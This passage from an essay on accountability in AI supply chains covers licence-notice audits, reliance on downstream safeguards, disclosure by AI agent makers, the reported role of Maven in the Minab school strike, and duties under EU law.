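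Developers seldom pass on even a plain copyright notice. A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Of 4,077 models with permissive labels, 95.8% lacked the full licence text that such licences require, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used models with both, only 5.75% kept the notice. A notice is a line or two that a developer can copy without understanding the model, and it embarrasses nobody. Developers who omit it are unlikely to pass on a growing list of the model's faults voluntarily.

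The same audit found that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets in the site's standard fields, so customers have reason to expect poor answers to their questions about data. Its findings were more hopeful for GitHub, where programmers share ordinary software and 74.2% of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the sites encourage different habits, because GitHub users expect a licence file in every project while Hugging Face users pick a licence as a label. If they are right, a site that copied the parent model's card and restrictions into each new model by default could do more than appealing to developers. Chae and colleagues propose research on tools of this kind.

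### What an individual developer can do

A developer who asks "do I have full control?" can nearly always answer no, because nobody in a supply chain does. Widder and Nafus suggest asking instead what the technology makes easier or harder. This question lets an individual developer apply Suchman's located accountability. The translation engineer could see that his demonstrations made it quicker to launch a biased service. He could then build a bias test into the code he gave away, so that skipping the test would take more effort than running it.

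Developers can ask this question and still not know how much help is too much. A compiler makes almost every program easier to write, including harmful ones, but few people would blame its author. The face detection team's decision was fairly easy because they could see a specific misuse and a specific part to remove. Developers higher up the supply chain may only be able to describe the misuse in their documentation and ask customers what they intend to do.

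A developer can also ask the right question without getting the changes she wants. In Widder's 2024 study, the only woman of colour on a virtual reality team worked on a product that showed every user a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that a person with one hand could use. She first cited research that inclusive products bring users back, then described putting on the headset and seeing hands that were not her colour. She worried that colleagues would treat this as a quirk of her identity, and didn't want to "rock the boat too much". They told her that nobody had asked for these features, and the team eventually made the hands grey.

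"Nobody" here meant no paying customer. Concern for users helped the body-scanning team raise problems, but this team used it as a reason to dismiss one. Widder asks people with technical standing to say openly what their measurements leave out, which might give experience like hers more weight. But she had also tried the business case, and that failed too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which covers 161 studies, likewise finds that practitioners have become more aware of ethical problems but often lack the training and organisational support to act on them.

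The garment-tracking project lapsed because a team quietly preferred other work, a tactic that can stop a project but can't get one built. The virtual-reality engineer needed her colleagues to spend time on new features, so she needed agreement from someone with authority over that time.

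## Whether upstream developers can rely on downstream safeguards

A developer who leaves a harm to someone later in the supply chain is counting on a downstream safeguard, a protection that a later actor will add, such as a filter, a test in the setting of use or a check on customers. The translation engineer did this when he left bias to the client. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The upstream developer cannot foresee how people will use the component.
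2. A later actor knows the setting in which people will use it.
3. That actor has the means to add a safeguard and accepts the task.
4. The information that the safeguard requires reaches that actor.

Developers who cannot foresee how their system will be used have reason to leave a safeguard to a later actor who knows the setting. But this does not show that the later actor has put one in place, which depends on whether they accepted the task and received the information they needed.

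The interviews in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* do little to undermine the claims about foresight and setting. One participant had worked closely with a customer to build a system at the customer's site, but had no way of knowing what the customer did with it after the prototype phase. Still, a company partly chooses how much it knows about its customers. Another participant's employer released its machine learning framework both as open source that anyone could take and as a download that required signing up with an email address. The participant preferred the sign-up because "we can be far more in touch with our customers".

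The interviews are much stronger evidence against the claims about acceptance and information. Even the virtual-reality lead, who worked close to the end use, left much of the task to colleagues. A later actor who accepts the task may lack the means to do it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft funded, notes that the companies that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. The final users may not know about failures that the developer has already identified. They could learn about them from model cards, but these tend to get shorter as models change hands.

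A developer therefore cannot assume that a downstream safeguard exists without asking.

### An illustration with invented numbers

If four actors handle a component and each has an independent 0.5 probability of catching a particular fault, all four miss it with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so they catch it 94% of the time. If each actor checks less carefully because the others are supposed to be checking, and each one's probability of catching the fault drops to 0.1, all four miss it with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and they catch it only 34% of the time. One actor who kept checking properly would do better, catching it 50% of the time, and it would take 27 of the less careful actors to get back to 94%.

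The 94% also depends on the checks being independent. If all four actors run the same test on the same data, they will miss the same faults, so the four checks will catch no more than one would.

Nobody has measured how much real developers relax their own checks, and sometimes they are right to do so. An engineer who drops a check because a better-placed colleague has agreed to do it may improve the result. The example goes wrong because all four drop the check.

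### What the makers of AI agents disclose

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, usually combine one company's model with another company's software and a customer's instructions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A weakness in one of these model families could therefore affect many products at once, and companies that test different products may share a blind spot. The concentration also helps outside evaluators, who can focus on a handful of models.

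Platforms on which customers build their own agents generally leave guardrails to those customers. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI, in its AgentKit, offer optional protective modules but say little about any built-in ones. Seven of 13 business platforms describe ways to set up guardrails but no sandboxing, which limits the systems an agent can reach. Business customers usually also have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

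HubSpot's Breeze lets a business create an agent by filling in a template, and the agent can then run by itself whenever a database record changes. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither can fully see or control what the other contributes. The index covers only agents that people can use without software engineering skills, so the person responsible for the guardrails may never have written code.

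Staufer and colleagues found references to a published AI safety framework for 15 of the 30 agents in their index, and no documentation of one for ten. Certificates for general matters such as data security are more common, and only five agents have none documented. But they found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An agent's tools, memory and permissions can make it dangerous in ways that tests of the underlying model will not reveal. Staufer and colleagues warn of "accountability diffusion", in which no company is clearly responsible and documents about the model alone falsely reassure buyers.

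The other 26 agents may still have been tested. The index uses only public information and corrections from companies, and it records "None found" where it has no information and "None" where it has confirmed that something is absent. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some tests probably remain unpublished. But an unpublished test is of little use to a model supplier unless a contract gives the supplier access to the results.

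### Why many defences have to sit downstream

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an argument for downstream safeguards that doesn't rest on developers' convenience. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that safety depends largely on context, and that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the attacker need not show the model. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

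Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If the model had to screen requests, it would help some attackers and refuse some honest users. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they still want people to test models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

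A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but objects to a blanket rule, because some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it. Agents have also weakened the argument about context since 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the page and sends the message has most of the attack in its context, although a careful attacker could divide the work among several agents.

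Widder and Nafus agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no upstream developer can guarantee safety, but they differ over how much one should do anyway. Widder and Nafus favour even imperfect obstacles to misuse, while the phishing example suggests that these may mostly inconvenience honest people. Whether an obstacle is worthwhile seems to depend on how much it burdens those people. Removing parts of its face detection tools allowed one team to hinder misuse with little effect on ordinary customers, whereas a ban on emails would inconvenience nearly everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly when they consider it worthwhile for a developer to refuse all nude images, because the model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented.

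Narayanan and Kapoor hardly conflict with Widder and Nafus on responsibility. They write that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. They also want whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which is easier than judging each request because an account's history may contain hundreds of requests. An engineer who cited their essay to show that misuse is solely the client's responsibility would omit its conclusion.

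Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples of downstream defences also seem to conflict with the third premise. The companies that scan email are often not customers of the model's developer and never agreed to deal with the problems its model causes. Their filters may work well, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

### How far along the chain an actor can see

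Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who they deal with in turn, but may know nothing about anyone further away. Even a home thermostat can depend on a national weather service that takes readings from other people's thermometers. The chain can also change while a system is running, so a list of participants drawn up in advance could miss some of them. For example, one company's software may detect a face in a video, send the picture to a second company to identify the person, and then alert a third.

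The horizon makes it hard to do the risk assessments that many laws and company policies require. An assessor needs to know how an AI system was built and how it will be used, and often nobody knows enough about both. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that risk management suits these supply chains at all. Their point also limits the second premise. A hospital that knows its patients thoroughly may still be unable to choose a good test for a model if it doesn't know what data the model was trained on.

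A supplier that sees little of how its model is used still has some power over that use. A company that offers a model over the internet keeps it on computers it owns or rents, writes the contract, and can change or withdraw the service at any time. Yet Cobbe and colleagues found that such companies typically made few or no checks on who their customers were or what they intended, while disclaiming liability for what happened. They suggest that suppliers identify their customers as banks do and monitor for misuse, though each measure would let suppliers see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

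### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July mentioned at least 168 deaths.

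The supply chain behind the targeting was short. Palantir supplied the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help plan strikes, and Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the military used Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons.

Each party has said little about its own part:

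- **Anthropic.** Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).
- **Palantir.** The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
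- **The US government.** President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation, as ProPublica reported. An official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

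The most detailed account comes from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended attacking it. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

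The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target unless they compared new pictures with old ones.

It has not been established whether Claude had any part in selecting the school, or whether Maven's recommendation involved a language model. The public does not know what the people who approved the strike looked at, or for how long. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

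If Bloomberg's sources are right, the case weakens even the claim that the last actor in the supply chain knows the setting in which the system is used. The US military had satellites, analysts and a note about the school, yet the people checking the target apparently did not have the relevant facts. Having a human make the final decision is a downstream safeguard whose value depends on what that person knows and has time to check. Maven reportedly cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

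Amodei's uncertainty is what one would expect from the accountability horizon, since the military was two steps away from Anthropic and its operations were secret. Access to the target list might not have helped Anthropic, because the list described a school as a military facility. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such errors for human review. Palantir was better placed than Anthropic to address them, because an integrator could build that check without foreseeing any particular target.

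### Duties along the chain in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, on its "provider", the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, a downstream company takes over that role if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

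Article 25 also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will give. This nearly makes the fourth premise a legal duty. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the Act for making downstream companies answer for how a model was trained, while the company that trained it might face no duties. The duty to cooperate partly addresses this objection. The Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have governed targeting software like Maven even in Europe.

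European law also takes a narrower view of what a developer "cannot foresee". Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They argue, mainly from court decisions in common-law countries, that a harm is foreseeable if its general kind is, even when nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. On that view, the translation engineer could not defend himself by saying he didn't know which client would publish a biased translation.

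The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation after an injury, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer built the component in and it made the product defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and neither can reduce its liability by showing that a third party's mistake also contributed. But the component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions.

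These rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the result. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would normally not cover a biased translation that led to someone losing a job.
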